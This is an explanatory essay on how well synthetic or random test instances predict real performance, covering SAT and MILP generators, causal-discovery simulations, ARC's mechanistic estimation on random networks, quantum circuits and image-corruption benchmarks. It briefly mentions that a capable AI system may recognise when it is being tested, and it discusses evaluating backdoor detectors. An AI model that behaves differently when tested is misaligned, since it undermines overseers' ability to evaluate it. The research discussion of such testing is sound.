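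They trace this to the way G2SAT builds a formula. It breaks the clauses of a real formula into pieces with one variable each, and a network then selects which pieces to merge. The network tends to repeat the same kinds of merge, and the tightly connected set of clauses that made the original hard does not reappear. Their generator keeps that set, called the *unsatisfiable core*, shuffles its variable names, clause order and negations, and builds new clauses around it. The new formulas are about as hard as the originals. However, much of that difficulty comes directly from a real formula, so the new formulas are semi-synthetic, and a set of them contains only as many kinds of hard core as the real formulas used to make it.

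Similar problems occur in *mixed-integer linear programming* (MILP), where the goal is to find the best solution that satisfies a set of linear constraints when some variables must be whole numbers. A solver first ignores the whole-number requirement. If a variable that must be whole comes out as 2.4, the solver *branches* into two subproblems, one where the variable is at most 2 and one where it is at least 3. The number of subproblems, or *nodes*, is a measure of difficulty.

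*Are Your Generated Instances Truly Useful?* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) scored generators on how closely their problems matched the originals on 11 structural features, with 1 meaning a perfect match. On auction problems, two generators scored almost the same, 0.88 and 0.87, but their problems differed greatly in difficulty. The solver Gurobi needed an average of 18.5 nodes for the original problems, 38 for the first generator's and about 6,500 for the second's. The true average for the second is higher, because Gurobi ran out of time on 120 of its 1,000 problems.

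Matching the difficulty is not enough either. On another type of problem, the generated instances and the originals needed similar numbers of nodes (10.9 and 14.3), but Gurobi's heuristics, quick routines for finding good solutions, succeeded only about 1.7 times per generated instance, compared with 18.9 times per original. Testing a new heuristic on these generated instances could badly mislead a developer. The originals in both comparisons also came from a generator, so these results measure how well the newer generators copy their training data, which may not be realistic.

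### Learned solvers on real collections

Learned solvers depend on generators more than hand-written solvers do because they need many training instances. *Teaching LLMs to Generate Challenging MILP Instances via Solver Feedback* (2026) notes that MILP papers often test learned methods on the same four generated families. *LLM4Branch* (2026) used a language model to discover rules for choosing which variable to branch on. Rules discovered on one of these families often beat the solver's default rule on the others, which shows transfer, but only between generated families.

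MIPLIB, a standard library of MILP instances drawn largely from practical problems, is a harder test. *Learning Branching Policies for MILPs with Proximal Policy Optimization* (2025) compared a learned branching rule with classical ones on MIPLIB-type instances. The learned rule had an overall score of 2,945, where lower is better, compared with 10,405 for choosing variables at random and 1,982 for reliability pseudocost branching, a classical rule based on the observed effects of earlier branches. The learned rule beat the classical one by a factor of 16 on one instance and lost by a factor of 52 on another. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the training data, but it shows that a learned rule can be much better than chance on real problems and still be a poor replacement for an existing method.

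Tests like this are difficult to run because MIPLIB is small and varied. *Towards Foundation Models for Mixed Integer Linear Programming* (2024) trained a model on many generated problem classes and then on part of MIPLIB. On the rest of MIPLIB, the model beat all the baselines at predicting how much the whole-number requirement changes the best objective value. But the study left out branching because only 13 MIPLIB instances took between 20 and 300 seconds to solve. *CoCo-MILP* (2025) used a separate training set for each MIPLIB target, since training on the whole collection is often infeasible. Good results from that setup are not evidence that a model can handle a kind of problem it had not trained on.

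Learned SAT solvers are further behind. *Neural Approaches to SAT Solving* (2025) states that its networks cannot compete with the best solvers on real-world benchmarks, where formulas may have millions of variables. Networks that assist a classical solver are more promising. In *Learning from Algorithm Feedback*, Tönshoff and Grohe (2025) trained a network to adjust the priority a solver gives each variable. This more than doubled the solver's speed in some cases, but the network was trained for a particular family of formulas.

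Fu, Tompkins and colleagues (2025), in *Structure based SAT dataset for analysing GNN generalisation*, tested how well networks trained on small random formulas could tell satisfiable formulas from unsatisfiable ones in other families. Guessing gives 50% accuracy on the generated families. The table shows the range of accuracy for one type of network, which varied with the part of the random training set it learned from.

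| Test formulas | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random 3-SAT | 88–94% |
| Scale-free with communities (the 2017 generator) | 87–95% |
| Community attachment | 64–76% |
| Finding cliques in a graph | 49–57% |
| Industrial | 57–86% |

The same networks perform quite differently on formulas from the two industrial-looking generators, so a researcher who had used only the 2017 generator would have been too optimistic. The industrial result covers only 12 small formulas, so it is too uncertain to show which generator better predicts performance on industrial formulas.

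*On the Expressive Power of GNNs for Boolean Satisfiability* (2026) suggests one reason why random formulas are poor training data for these networks. GNNs treat a formula as a graph and pass information between neighbouring points, so they cannot distinguish two literals whose surroundings look the same. In random formulas, they can soon tell almost all literals apart. This is harder in industrial and designed formulas, so good results on random formulas can hide the weakness.

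### A shortcut in simulated causal data

A generator can also make a problem too easy by leaving a clue to the answer in the data. *Causal discovery* methods try to infer from data which variables cause which. Researchers rarely know the true answer for real data, so they simulate data instead. They generate a random graph with arrows from causes to effects, then compute each variable as a weighted sum of its causes plus random noise.

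Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald (*Beware of the Simulated DAG!*, 2021) noticed that in such data the variance, or how widely a variable's values spread, tends to grow from cause to effect. Suppose A causes B and B causes C, both weights are 1.5, and each variable has noise with variance 1. Then A has variance 1, B has 1.5² × 1 + 1 = 3.25, and C has 1.5² × 3.25 + 1, or about 8.3. Sorting the variables from lowest to highest variance gives the correct causal order. Common simulations draw weights with sizes between 0.5 and 2, so two-thirds of them are above 1 and increase the variance even before the noise is added.

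Reisach and colleagues measured this pattern with *varsortability*, the share of causal paths that lead from a lower-variance variable to a higher-variance one. It averaged above 0.94 in their linear simulations, where 0.5 would mean that variance carries no information. They then wrote a deliberately simple method that sorts the variables by variance and uses ordinary regression to decide which earlier variables affect each later one. This method matched NOTEARS and GOLEM, which had performed remarkably well on simulated data.

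After every variable was rescaled to have variance 1, the simple method did no better than with a random order, and NOTEARS and the main version of GOLEM did far worse than before. Rescaling changes the units but not what causes what. On a real data set about proteins, varsortability was only 0.57, and neither NOTEARS nor GOLEM was consistently ahead. Their success in simulation therefore probably depended on a pattern in the variances that was nearly absent from this data set.

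Rescaling removes only part of the clue. In the example, the correlation is 0.83 between A and B and 0.94 between B and C, whatever the units. Reisach and colleagues showed that guessing the direction of a causal chain from where the correlations grow stronger works better than chance, even on rescaled data.

### Three checks

These cases suggest three checks of a generator. One is whether methods rank in the same order on its instances as on real instances that its designers did not use to build it. The comparison should include different kinds of methods, such as CDCL and lookahead, because a generator can easily rank a strong and a weak version of the same program correctly. If the rankings agree, the generator is useful for choosing among those methods. G2SAT shows that the same generator may be useless for predicting running times, and the ranking may not hold for a new method that depends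 on structure none of the tested methods used. This check is impossible without real instances, which many safety methods lack, and a claim of realism then means only that the generated instances look realistic.

Another check is whether a trivial method succeeds. Suppose a researcher tests a backdoor detector on 100 clean models and 100 backdoored ones, and happens to train the backdoored ones for longer. A rule based only on the overall size of a model's weights might separate the two groups. If the rule does as well as the detector, the detector's score is no evidence that it can find backdoors. The detector may still be able to find them, since it and the rule could be succeeding for different reasons.

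To find out, the researcher can remove the incidental regularity, here by training both groups for equally long, and repeat the test. If the detector's score drops sharply, the detector probably relied on the difference in training. The change might also have made the backdoors harder to find, so it helps to include a control method that has no reason to depend on training time. In causal discovery, some methods can serve as controls because they ignore the scale of the data by design. If the detector's score stays high, the researcher should look for a new trivial rule that works on the corrected models, because removing one difference can leave another, as happened with the correlations after rescaling.

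## Deciding when a random case is the right first test: circuits and neural networks

Mathematicians can often work out in advance how a method will behave on purely random instances, which is harder to do for structured ones. For random k-SAT, this knowledge was little help in choosing a solver for industrial formulas. But for some other problems, results derived for random inputs hold almost unchanged for very different inputs. This depends largely on whether many small effects average out or build up.

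### Universality

The sum of a thousand dice rolls and the number of heads in a thousand coin tosses both closely follow a Gaussian distribution, or bell curve, even though a die and a coin behave very differently. The two distributions differ only in their mean and variance. This is an example of *universality*, in which a result derived for one kind of random input also holds for many others because it depends only on averages over many weak contributions. Researchers can then do the mathematics for Gaussian inputs, where it is easiest, and apply the answer to those other inputs.

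Compressed sensing is a well-tested example. The aim is to reconstruct an image from fewer measurements than it has pixels, for instance to shorten an MRI scan. Suppose most of the pixels are zero, but we don't know which, and each measurement is a weighted sum of all the pixels. Many images fit the measurements, so the usual method picks the one with the smallest sum of absolute pixel values. For Gaussian weights and large images, theory predicts a sharp threshold. With 1,000 pixels and 500 measurements, the method should almost always succeed if clearly fewer than 190 pixels are nonzero, and almost always fail if clearly more are.

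Real scanners do not use Gaussian weights. Donoho and Tanner (2009), in *Observed Universality of Phase Transitions in High-Dimensional Geometry*, solved millions of these problems with several other kinds of measurement. The thresholds all looked the same by eye and agreed extremely well with the Gaussian theory. Statistical tests detected differences, but these shrank as the problems grew. This transfer is unusually strong because the Gaussian case predicted the level of performance, not just a ranking.

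Donoho and Tanner left open the question of exactly which kinds of measurement share the Gaussian threshold. Measurements that each read a single pixel do not share it, because the scanner's 500 measurements would then miss at least half of the image, and no method could recover the missing part. Measuring how strongly the image contains various wave patterns avoids this problem, because every pixel contributes a little to every measurement.

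### Gaussian data in place of real data

Universality can also help predict how well a model learns. A *learning curve* shows how a model's error changes with the number of training examples. For simple models, theorists can calculate it exactly if the data are Gaussian. But real data often form clusters, such as indoor and outdoor photographs. In *Are Gaussian data all you need?*, Pesce, Krzakala and colleagues (2023) studied when a single Gaussian is still enough to predict the error of models that base their predictions on a weighted sum of the inputs.

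Whether the Gaussian prediction holds depends on how the correct labels relate to the clusters, such as indoor and outdoor photographs. If the label depends on a combination of pixel values that is unrelated to whether the scene is indoors, that combination may follow a single bell curve, and the prediction can then hold. But if the label depends on brightness, and outdoor photographs are much brighter, the brightness values form two humps. A single Gaussian with the same mean and variance would put many photographs in the gap between the humps, where there are almost none, so the learning curve it predicts can be wrong.

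A compromise is to use several Gaussians, one for each cluster, which restores the clusters and leaves everything else random. *Universality laws for Gaussian mixtures in generalized linear models* (2023) shows that results for such mixtures hold more widely, including for data from a GAN, a type of neural network that generates images. Anyone using Gaussian test data should therefore first check whether the labels depend on the clusters, since this matters more than whether the data look Gaussian overall.

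### Estimating behaviour without running the network

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on the theory of AI alignment, uses random neural networks as the starting point for its research. It wants to estimate how often an AI system would do something catastrophic. ARC's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* (2026) points out that sampling random inputs is likely to miss rare catastrophes, and that a highly intelligent system may also recognize when it is being tested.

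*Competing with sampling* (Neyman, Lecomte and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of how knowing a system's structure could help in estimating the probability of a rare catastrophe. If the catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million, its probability is 10⁻¹⁸, and estimating it by sampling would take roughly 10¹⁸ inputs. Someone who knows that the conditions are independent can estimate each one's probability separately, with about 3 million inputs in total, and multiply the results.

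ARC wants an algorithm that uses facts like this and is at least as accurate as sampling for the same amount of computation. It calls the estimates it is looking for *mechanistic*, meaning that they are derived from how the network works, without assuming that untested inputs will behave like tested ones.

Wu and colleagues built such an algorithm to estimate the average output of a given wide random *multilayer perceptron* (MLP), one of the simplest kinds of neural network. The network's *width*, n, is the number of neurons in each hidden layer. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and applies an *activation function* to it. The default is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The weights are independent Gaussians with variance 2/n, and the inputs are also Gaussian.

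One version of the algorithm tracks the mean and variance of every neuron, and the *covariance* of every pair, which measures how much the two rise and fall together:

1. It starts with the inputs, which have mean 0, variance 1 and no covariance.
2. It works out the means, variances and covariances of the weighted sums in the next layer. This step adds no new error.
3. It treats each sum as Gaussian and calculates the mean and variance of the neuron's output after ReLU.
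4. It updates the covariance of each pair by multiplying it by one factor for each neuron, which reflects how closely that neuron's output follows its sum.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 for each hidden layer, applies the final weights and returns the means.

If a neuron's sum has mean 0 and variance 1, its output after ReLU has mean 1/√(2π), or about 0.40, and variance 1/2 − 1/(2π), or about 0.34. If the sums of two such neurons have covariance 0.1, the algorithm multiplies that by 1/2 for each neuron and estimates the covariance of their outputs as 0.025. The exact value for Gaussian sums is 0.0258.

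Step 3 works because of universality. The output of a ReLU neuron is far from Gaussian, since in this example it is zero half the time. But each neuron in the next layer adds up n such outputs with small random weights, so its sum is nearly Gaussian, and gets closer to Gaussian as the network gets wider.

The algorithm can reduce the remaining error by tracking higher-order *cumulants*. The first-order cumulants of a distribution are its means, and the second-order ones are its variances and covariances. Cumulants above second order are all zero for a Gaussian, so they measure how far a distribution is from Gaussian. If the algorithm tracks cumulants up to order K, its mean squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/nᴷ as the network's width n grows.

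### Error and cost compared with sampling

Sampling with N inputs gives a mean squared error of about 1/N, in units of the output's variance. For a network of width n, the five-step version above with K = 2 takes about as much computation as running n inputs through the network, but its error is of order 1/n² instead of 1/n. At width 256, ignoring constant factors, that is 1/65,536 instead of 1/256.

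Higher orders need many more numbers, so Wu and colleagues found a compact way to store them. They proved that, for any fixed depth, the algorithm can then reach a mean squared error of order ε² in time proportional to n/ε², compared with n²/ε² for sampling. The proof requires ε² to be no larger than about 1/n². It applies to polynomial activation functions, while the evidence for ReLU is experimental.

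In experiments on ReLU networks of width 256, the best versions beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000 with two hidden layers and by a factor of 10 to 100 with four. Wu and colleagues obtained the reference answers by running about 17 billion random inputs. An advantage of random networks as test cases is that anyone with enough computing power can get ground truth to high precision.

To test rare events, they replaced the last ReLU with a function that outputs 1 when its input exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise, so its average output is a probability. They gave the algorithm a budget comparable to 5,695 samples. With that many samples, sampling is worse than guessing zero for any probability below about 1 in 5,695. The algorithm's relative error was still under 30% for probabilities 100 times lower than that.

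These comparisons count arithmetic operations. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) reports that the algorithm often took longer to run than sampling, because the team had not seriously tried to optimise it for hardware.

### Deep and narrow networks

The algorithm's advantage over sampling shrinks as networks get deeper. Each layer adds error and passes on the errors from earlier layers, whereas sampling's error does not grow with depth. Wu and colleagues conjecture that their algorithm's error is at most a constant times (L/n)ᴷ, where L is the number of hidden layers. With eight hidden layers and a width of 256, the algorithm did worse than sampling once K reached 4. In narrow networks, tracking more cumulants can even increase the error. It is an open question whether any mechanistic method can match sampling on very deep random networks.

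In 2026, ARC and the contest platform AIcrowd offered $100,000 in prizes for better algorithms. Contestants could use any method, but ARC strongly expected the best ones to avoid sampling entirely. The first main phase used networks 256 neurons wide and 32 layers deep. *A technique census of Phase 1* (2026), written by a contestant, reviews the published entries. ARC's third-order method was 46 times better than sampling at depth 4, but at depth 32 it was unstable and only 1.3 times better.

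The best published entries all ran inputs through the network, though in clever ways. For example, one team used a quick Gaussian calculation to find neurons that were almost always on or almost always off, and concentrated its samples on the others. Most contestants did not publish their methods, so the review may have missed better ones. Two entries had errors too low for any published technique to explain, but both disappeared from the leaderboard after a rescore.

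The second phase used networks 1,024 neurons wide and 16 layers deep (AIcrowd, *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*). This reduces L/n from 1/8 to 1/64, so for K = 3 the conjectured limit on the error falls by a factor of 512. Both phases used random networks, but the networks' shape alone could determine whether sampling or a mechanistic method performs better. Reports of results on "random networks" should therefore give the width and depth.

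### Structure versus randomness

Trained networks are a bigger problem for ARC's algorithm than deep ones. The algorithm starts from a Gaussian approximation and corrects it with low-order cumulants. Training can make specific higher-order cumulants important, and the algorithm would then discard information it needs. Wu and colleagues propose treating a trained network's weights as partly structured and partly random, an approach borrowed from the mathematician Terence Tao. Default assumptions, such as independence, would cover the random part. A separate procedure would find the structure and pass it to the estimator as "advice".

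Neyman and colleagues illustrate this with a circuit that takes 100 input bits and outputs 0 or 1. A default assumption might put its average output at 0.5, when the true average is 0.49. Perhaps only the first ten bits affect the output, and by chance 49% of their 1,024 combinations give a 1. The advice would be that only the first ten bits matter. The estimator would still have to try all 1,024 combinations, because the 49% has no deeper explanation.

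This approach assumes that a network never behaves in a very unlikely way without a structural reason, which ARC calls the *no-coincidence principle*. To apply it, researchers need to know what a network without structure looks like. *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (Dunbar and Aaronson, 2025) proposes wide random networks whose activation functions have an average output of zero, because such networks give nearly independent outputs. Plain ReLU does not qualify, since its average output in the example above was 0.40. So even a baseline meant to have no structure depends on how the random network is built.

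### Is a random network a sensible place to start?

ARC had already tried estimating the probability of rare outputs on small transformers, the type of network used in language models. White-box methods beat naive sampling on these transformers, according to a summary of Jacob Hilton's talk *Low probability estimation* (2025), but the team then moved to simpler random networks. ARC compares its plan to a proof by induction. Random networks are the base case because every network is random before training. The inductive step would be to update the advice each time training changes the weights.

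The case for testing on random networks first is strongest if trained networks are a mixture of structure and randomness. An estimator would then need good default assumptions for the random part, however well it modeled the structure. Mistakes in those assumptions are also easier to find on random networks. When Wu and colleagues removed two technical corrections from their algorithm, its error no longer shrank as the networks got wider. On a trained network, it would have been hard to tell whether the error came from a faulty default or undiscovered structure.

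The main objection is that a random network cannot test whether a method finds structure, because it has almost none to find. ARC could keep improving its scores on random networks without making any progress on the inductive step, which may be much harder. Neyman and colleagues do not expect their cumulant method to work even on a network with one hidden layer if the second layer of weights is trained. They have made progress on that case with other tools, but have not solved it. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), a personal account by an ARC researcher, says that the group does not fully understand any non-trivial problem of this type, and that continued failure on simple examples would be "a huge red flag".

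Wu and colleagues also have a little evidence from using their estimates to train a small network to imitate a larger random one. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training, possibly because the small network stopped being random as it learned.

ARC's choice is reasonable, since its plan needs a method for the random part. But the results so far come from wide, shallow, untrained networks, and are very weak evidence about whether the method will detect dangerous behaviour in a trained one. A random network would be a poor first test for a method that works only by exploiting structure. CDCL solvers do badly on large random formulas, and a researcher who had tested them only on those might have abandoned the best tool for industrial formulas. Random networks can still be useful as a control for such methods, for example to check whether sparse autoencoders, an interpretability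 tool, find apparently meaningful features in an untrained network.

### Random and structured circuits on the same quantum processor

Nobody yet knows how much ARC's results will change on structured instances. Researchers in quantum computing have measured this kind of change directly for quantum programs. A quantum program, or *circuit*, applies operations called gates to qubits, the quantum counterparts of bits. Its width is the number of qubits, and its depth is the number of layers of gates. Every gate is slightly inaccurate, so circuits fail once they are large enough. Researchers often judge a processor by running random circuits of increasing size and seeing how quickly the results get worse.

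In *Measuring the Capabilities of Quantum Computers*, Proctor, Rudinger and colleagues (2020) ran random and structured circuits on the same eight processors. They obtained ground truth with *mirror circuits*, which apply a sequence of gates and then effectively reverse it, so a perfect processor would output a known string of bits. They added layers to keep the circuit sensitive to errors despite the reversal.

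The structured circuits were *periodic*, meaning they repeated a short pattern of gates. Proctor and colleagues matched them with random circuits of the same width and depth and about the same share of two-qubit gates. They ran 40 circuits of each kind at a range of sizes. A circuit succeeded if its chance of giving the right answer, adjusted for lucky guesses, was at least 1/e, or about 37%.

On every processor, the worst periodic circuits did worse than the worst random ones. One processor, Aspen 4, succeeded on every one-qubit random circuit up to depth 128 but failed on periodic circuits of depth 32. Overall, structured circuits failed at sizes up to ten times smaller than random circuits did.

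For example, suppose every gate rotates a qubit one degree too far. If a circuit repeats the same rotation 100 times, the qubit ends up 100 degrees off, and the chance of a wrong result is sin²(50°), or about 59%. In a random circuit, the errors point in different directions. If each of 100 errors is equally likely to be one degree forwards or backwards, they typically add up to only about 10 degrees, because the typical total of random steps grows with the square root of their number. The chance of a wrong result is then below 1%, even though the gates are just as inaccurate.

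Structure can also make errors cancel. If the rotations alternate forwards and backwards, the total error never exceeds one degree. *A Practical Introduction to Benchmarking and Characterization of Quantum Computers* (2024) explains that when errors are systematic in this way, results typically vary much more between periodic circuits than between random ones. A researcher who ran only random circuits would see consistent results and might wrongly conclude that circuit size was enough to predict success.

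Manufacturers' published error rates had a similar weakness. Proctor and colleagues used them to predict the success of every circuit they ran. The predictions were usually right for the average random circuit with one or two qubits. Across all the circuits, however, the predictions were too optimistic, and the actual failure rates were widely scattered around them. The published error rates did not appear to be wrong, but they contained no information about how errors would combine.

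Proctor and colleagues therefore recommend testing both kinds of circuit. For each processor, they mapped the sizes at which all, some or none of the test circuits succeeded. At sizes where only some succeed, size alone is not enough to predict whether a new circuit will work. *Featuremetric benchmarking* (2025) extends these maps to circuit features other than width and depth. Programmers can also make real circuits more like random ones by randomising parts of an algorithm so that its errors average out, although they cannot remove all of its structure.

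A researcher could run a similar matched comparison on ARC's estimator by taking a small trained network and shuffling the weights within each layer of a copy, which keeps their values but destroys their arrangement. Extensive sampling would give the true average output of each network, as long as that average did not depend on very rare events. If the estimator beat sampling on the shuffled copy but not on the original, the cause would have to be the arrangement of the weights. The researcher could repeat the test on versions of the network saved during training to find out how early in training the estimator loses its advantage.

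## Measuring whether synthetic image corruptions predict natural failures

Researchers have scored hundreds of image classification models on both synthetic and real tests, an unusually large direct comparison. Their conclusions seem to conflict. A large 2020 study found that robustness to digitally corrupted images poorly predicted robustness on new photographs, while a 2025 study concluded that corrupted images are a reliable substitute for real bad weather. The conflict arises partly because the studies measured robustness differently.

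### Synthetic and natural tests

The usual synthetic test is ImageNet-C, which Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich introduced in 2019. It applies fifteen corruptions to ImageNet photographs, each at five levels of severity. The corruptions include random noise, blur, simulated snow and fog, and JPEG compression. A blurred photograph of a dog still shows a dog, so the original labels serve as the ground truth.

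*Adversarial perturbations* are another kind of synthetic test. The tester searches for a small change to the pixels that increases the model's error as much as possible, rather than adding random noise. The standard method calculates how changing each pixel would affect the error, shifts the pixels slightly in the direction that increases it, and repeats these steps while keeping the total change within a limit. For example, the limit might be 2 of the 255 brightness steps per pixel, a change people can hardly see.

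Natural tests use unmodified photographs. ImageNetV2 is Recht and colleagues' rebuilt version of the ImageNet test set, and ObjectNet shows familiar objects at odd angles and against varied backgrounds. Other tests use short runs of video frames that look almost the same to a person. The easier version scores the classifier on one chosen frame per clip, while the stricter version counts a clip as correct only if the classifier also gets every nearby frame right.

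### Separating robustness from accuracy

A model may do well on new photographs just because it is a better classifier in general. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, therefore defined *effective robustness* as accuracy beyond what a model's ordinary accuracy predicts:

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

Here acc₁(f) is the accuracy of model f on the ordinary test set, and acc₂(f) is its accuracy on the shifted one. The function β predicts a standard model's shifted accuracy from its ordinary accuracy. Taori and colleagues estimated β by fitting a straight line to the two accuracies of 78 models trained on ImageNet without any robustness technique. They first converted each accuracy p to log(p/(1 − p)), which stretches the scale near 0% and 100% and made the line fit better.

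Suppose model A scores 80% on the ordinary test and 75% on the shifted one, and model B scores 90% and 76%. Suppose also that standard models with 80% ordinary accuracy usually score 70% on the shifted test, and those with 90% usually score 80%. A then has an effective robustness of +5 points and B of −4, so A is more robust in this sense, although B gets more of the shifted images right.

A technique can also raise a model's effective robustness while lowering its accuracy on both the ordinary and shifted tests. Suppose it reduces ordinary accuracy from 80% to 65% and shifted accuracy from 70% to 62%. If a standard model with 65% ordinary accuracy would be expected to score 55% on the shifted test, the effective robustness is now +7 points, even though shifted accuracy has fallen by 8 points. Taori and colleagues call this change in shifted accuracy *relative robustness*, τ(f′) = acc₂(f′)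 − acc₂(f), where f′ is the model f after the technique is applied. A useful technique needs to make both effective robustness, ρ, and relative robustness, τ, positive.

Ignoring ordinary accuracy can even reverse the apparent relationship between two tests. In this invented example, standard models lose 30 points on corrupted images and 10 on new photographs:

| Model | Ordinary accuracy | Corrupted images | New photographs | ρ, corrupted | ρ, new |
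|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 33% | 49% | +3 | −1 |
| B | 70% | 37% | 61% | −3 | +1 |
| C | 80% | 53% | 69% | +3 | −1 |
| D | 90% | 57% | 81% | −3 | +1 |

The raw scores on corrupted images and new photographs have a Pearson correlation of 0.94, because better classifiers do better on both. But the two columns of effective robustness have a correlation of −1, so a developer who used corrupted images to choose a robustness technique here would always choose the wrong one.

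Gu and colleagues found correlations near 0.95 between accuracy on colour changes, such as altered brightness or saturation, and robustness across video frames. Taori and colleagues later found correlations of only about 0.1 to 0.5 after controlling for ordinary accuracy. They also used more carefully checked video clips, so the control may not explain the whole difference. One model they tested had been trained on images with altered saturation. It lost only 1% of accuracy when the saturation changed, compared with 12% for an ordinary model, but across video frames it lost 18%, compared with 19%.

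### Results from 204 ImageNet models

Taori and colleagues evaluated 204 models in 213 test conditions, including 86 models with a robustness technique and 30 trained on much more data. For the remaining, standard models, accuracy on ImageNet predicted accuracy on ImageNetV2 almost perfectly. Among the nonstandard models, the correlation between doing better on synthetic tests than their ImageNet accuracy predicted and doing better than predicted on ImageNetV2 was 0.24 for the average over image corruptions and −0.05 for adversarial attacks.

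For example, a common network, ResNet-50, scored 76.1% on ImageNet and 41.6% on corrupted images. A version trained with DeepAugment and AugMix, two techniques that alter the training images in elaborate ways, scored 75.8% and 58.3%, a gain of almost 17 points on the corrupted images. But its effective robustness on ImageNetV2 was −0.08 points, so it did about as well there as a standard model with the same ImageNet accuracy.

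These correlations are limited by how little the models varied in natural robustness. Nearly all of them had an effective robustness on ImageNetV2 between −1.4 and +2.1 points, and a correlation is hard to detect when one of the quantities barely varies. Still, training on corruptions can't have helped much with new photographs, or some of the models would have been well above that range.

Results differed on other natural tests. The average over corruptions had a correlation of −0.01 with effective robustness on ObjectNet, but 0.61 and 0.52 on single frames from the two video collections. Some individual corruptions predicted robustness better than the average did, but synthetic fog had a correlation of −0.64 with the stricter test on one of the video collections. Brightness had a correlation of 0.56 on ImageNetV2, yet a ResNet-50 trained on images with altered brightness had an effective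 robustness of −0.28 points there. A corruption can therefore help predict which existing models are robust without being useful to train on.

The correlation also depended on whether the corrupted images had been saved as JPEG files. When Taori and colleagues applied the brightness corruption in memory, its correlation with ObjectNet was 0.11. When they used corrupted images saved as JPEGs, it was 0.48. Reporting the result only as "robustness to brightness" would leave out a step that substantially changed it.

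### Where robustness did transfer

Adversarial training, which trains a model on images perturbed to fool it, helped with video. On the stricter tests, adversarially trained models had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on one video collection and 4.9 on the other. This is plausibly because neighbouring frames differ by small changes spread over many pixels, much like the perturbations in training. But adversarial training usually reduced ordinary accuracy too much to be worthwhile. The adversarially trained versions of ResNet-50 had an average relative robustness of −8.5 points on the first collection and −0.7 on the second, so a user who cared only about classifying video frames correctly would usually have done better with the ordinary model.

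DeepAugment helped with ImageNet-R, a collection of paintings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet objects. It makes new training images by passing existing ones through an image-processing network whose internal values have been distorted. Combined with AugMix, it gave one model an effective robustness of 11.2 points on ImageNet-R, but none on ImageNetV2 or ObjectNet. Robustness to corruptions had a correlation of 0.35 with robustness on ImageNet-R across all the non-standard models, and 0.76 among models with robustness techniques other than adversarial training. Corrupted images could therefore have helped a developer compare augmentation methods for use on artwork, but would have been much less useful for comparing all kinds of model.

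Training on larger and more diverse data was the only approach that helped on several natural tests. The highest effective robustness on ImageNetV2 was 2.1 points, for a model trained on about 11,000 image classes instead of the usual 1,000. But a model trained on 300 million of Google's images had an effective robustness of −0.23 points, so more data did not always help. Gains on ImageNet-R were as high as 29.1 points, but the additional training images may have included drawings and paintings. If so, the models may have improved because they had seen more such images, which would not make them robust to other changes.

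This evidence covers only models from 2020 and earlier, most of which were trained only on ImageNet's 1,000 classes. It is strong evidence that an improvement on synthetic corruptions need not help on natural images, but weaker evidence about models trained on much of the web.

### Street scenes in real weather

In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) reached a more favourable conclusion for *semantic segmentation*, which labels every pixel of an image as road, car, pedestrian and so on. They used models trained on Cityscapes, a dataset of street photographs taken in ordinary weather in Germany and neighbouring countries. For the synthetic test, they applied fifteen common corruptions at medium severity to Cityscapes photographs. For the real test, they used ACDC, which contains photographs of similar streets at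 night and in fog, rain and snow.

The score for each class is the overlap between the predicted and true regions, divided by the total area that either covers. If a model marks 100 pixels as road, 100 pixels really are road, and 80 pixels are in both sets, the score is 80/120, or 67%. The overall score is the average over classes. Agnihotri and colleagues then measured how closely the models' real scores followed their synthetic ones:

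| Synthetic corruption | Real condition | Pearson correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 | All ACDC conditions | 0.759 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

A model's worst score on any of the fifteen corruptions was a slightly better predictor than its average.

A corruption's name is a poor guide to whether it will be useful. Synthetic frost, which overlays a semi-transparent picture of frost, predicted performance in real fog better than synthetic fog did. Synthetic snow doesn't look much like real snow to a person, but it had the highest correlation of all. The poor result for night is less surprising, since the brightness corruption makes pictures lighter.

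Agnihotri and colleagues' results for fog and night are a good reason to keep photographing such conditions, although they conclude from the overall correlation that researchers do not need to. A company choosing a model for foggy roads would learn little from the synthetic fog scores.

### Choosing corruptions for their predictive power

If some corruptions predict natural failures better than others, choosing among them may produce a better synthetic test. *Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (Laugros, Caplier and Ospici, 2021) starts with 40 corruptions and measures how much each pair overlaps. Two corruptions overlap if training a model on one also makes it robust to the other.

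For each pair, they compared a standard model s with a model m₁ trained on corruption 1 and a model m₂ trained on corruption 2. Let R₁(m) be a model's accuracy under corruption 1 divided by its accuracy on clean images, and define R₂(m) in the same way. The overlap is the average of two fractions, or zero if that average is negative:

½ × [(R₂(m₁) − R₂(s)) / (R₂(m₂) − R₂(s)) + (R₁(m₂) − R₁(s)) / (R₁(m₁) − R₁(s))]

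Suppose corruption 1 is blur and corruption 2 is noise. Under noise, the standard model keeps 40% of its clean accuracy, the model trained on noise keeps 90%, and the model trained on blur keeps 65%. Training on blur thus provides half the benefit of training on noise (25 points out of 50). Under blur, the standard model keeps 50%, the model trained on blur keeps 90%, and the model trained on noise keeps 60%, so training on noise provides a quarter of the benefit of training on blur (10 points out of 40). The overlap is the average of 0.5 and 0.25, or 0.375.

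Laugros and colleagues then grouped corruptions with similar patterns of overlap into six categories. Five were easy to interpret (spatial changes, blurs, lighting, fine-grained artefacts and colour distortions), and the sixth was a mixture. They checked the grouping on 21 other models. Robustness to two corruptions had an average correlation of 0.67 when the corruptions came from the same category and 0.10 when they did not. A test with ten kinds of noise and one colour change therefore mostly measures robustness to noise.

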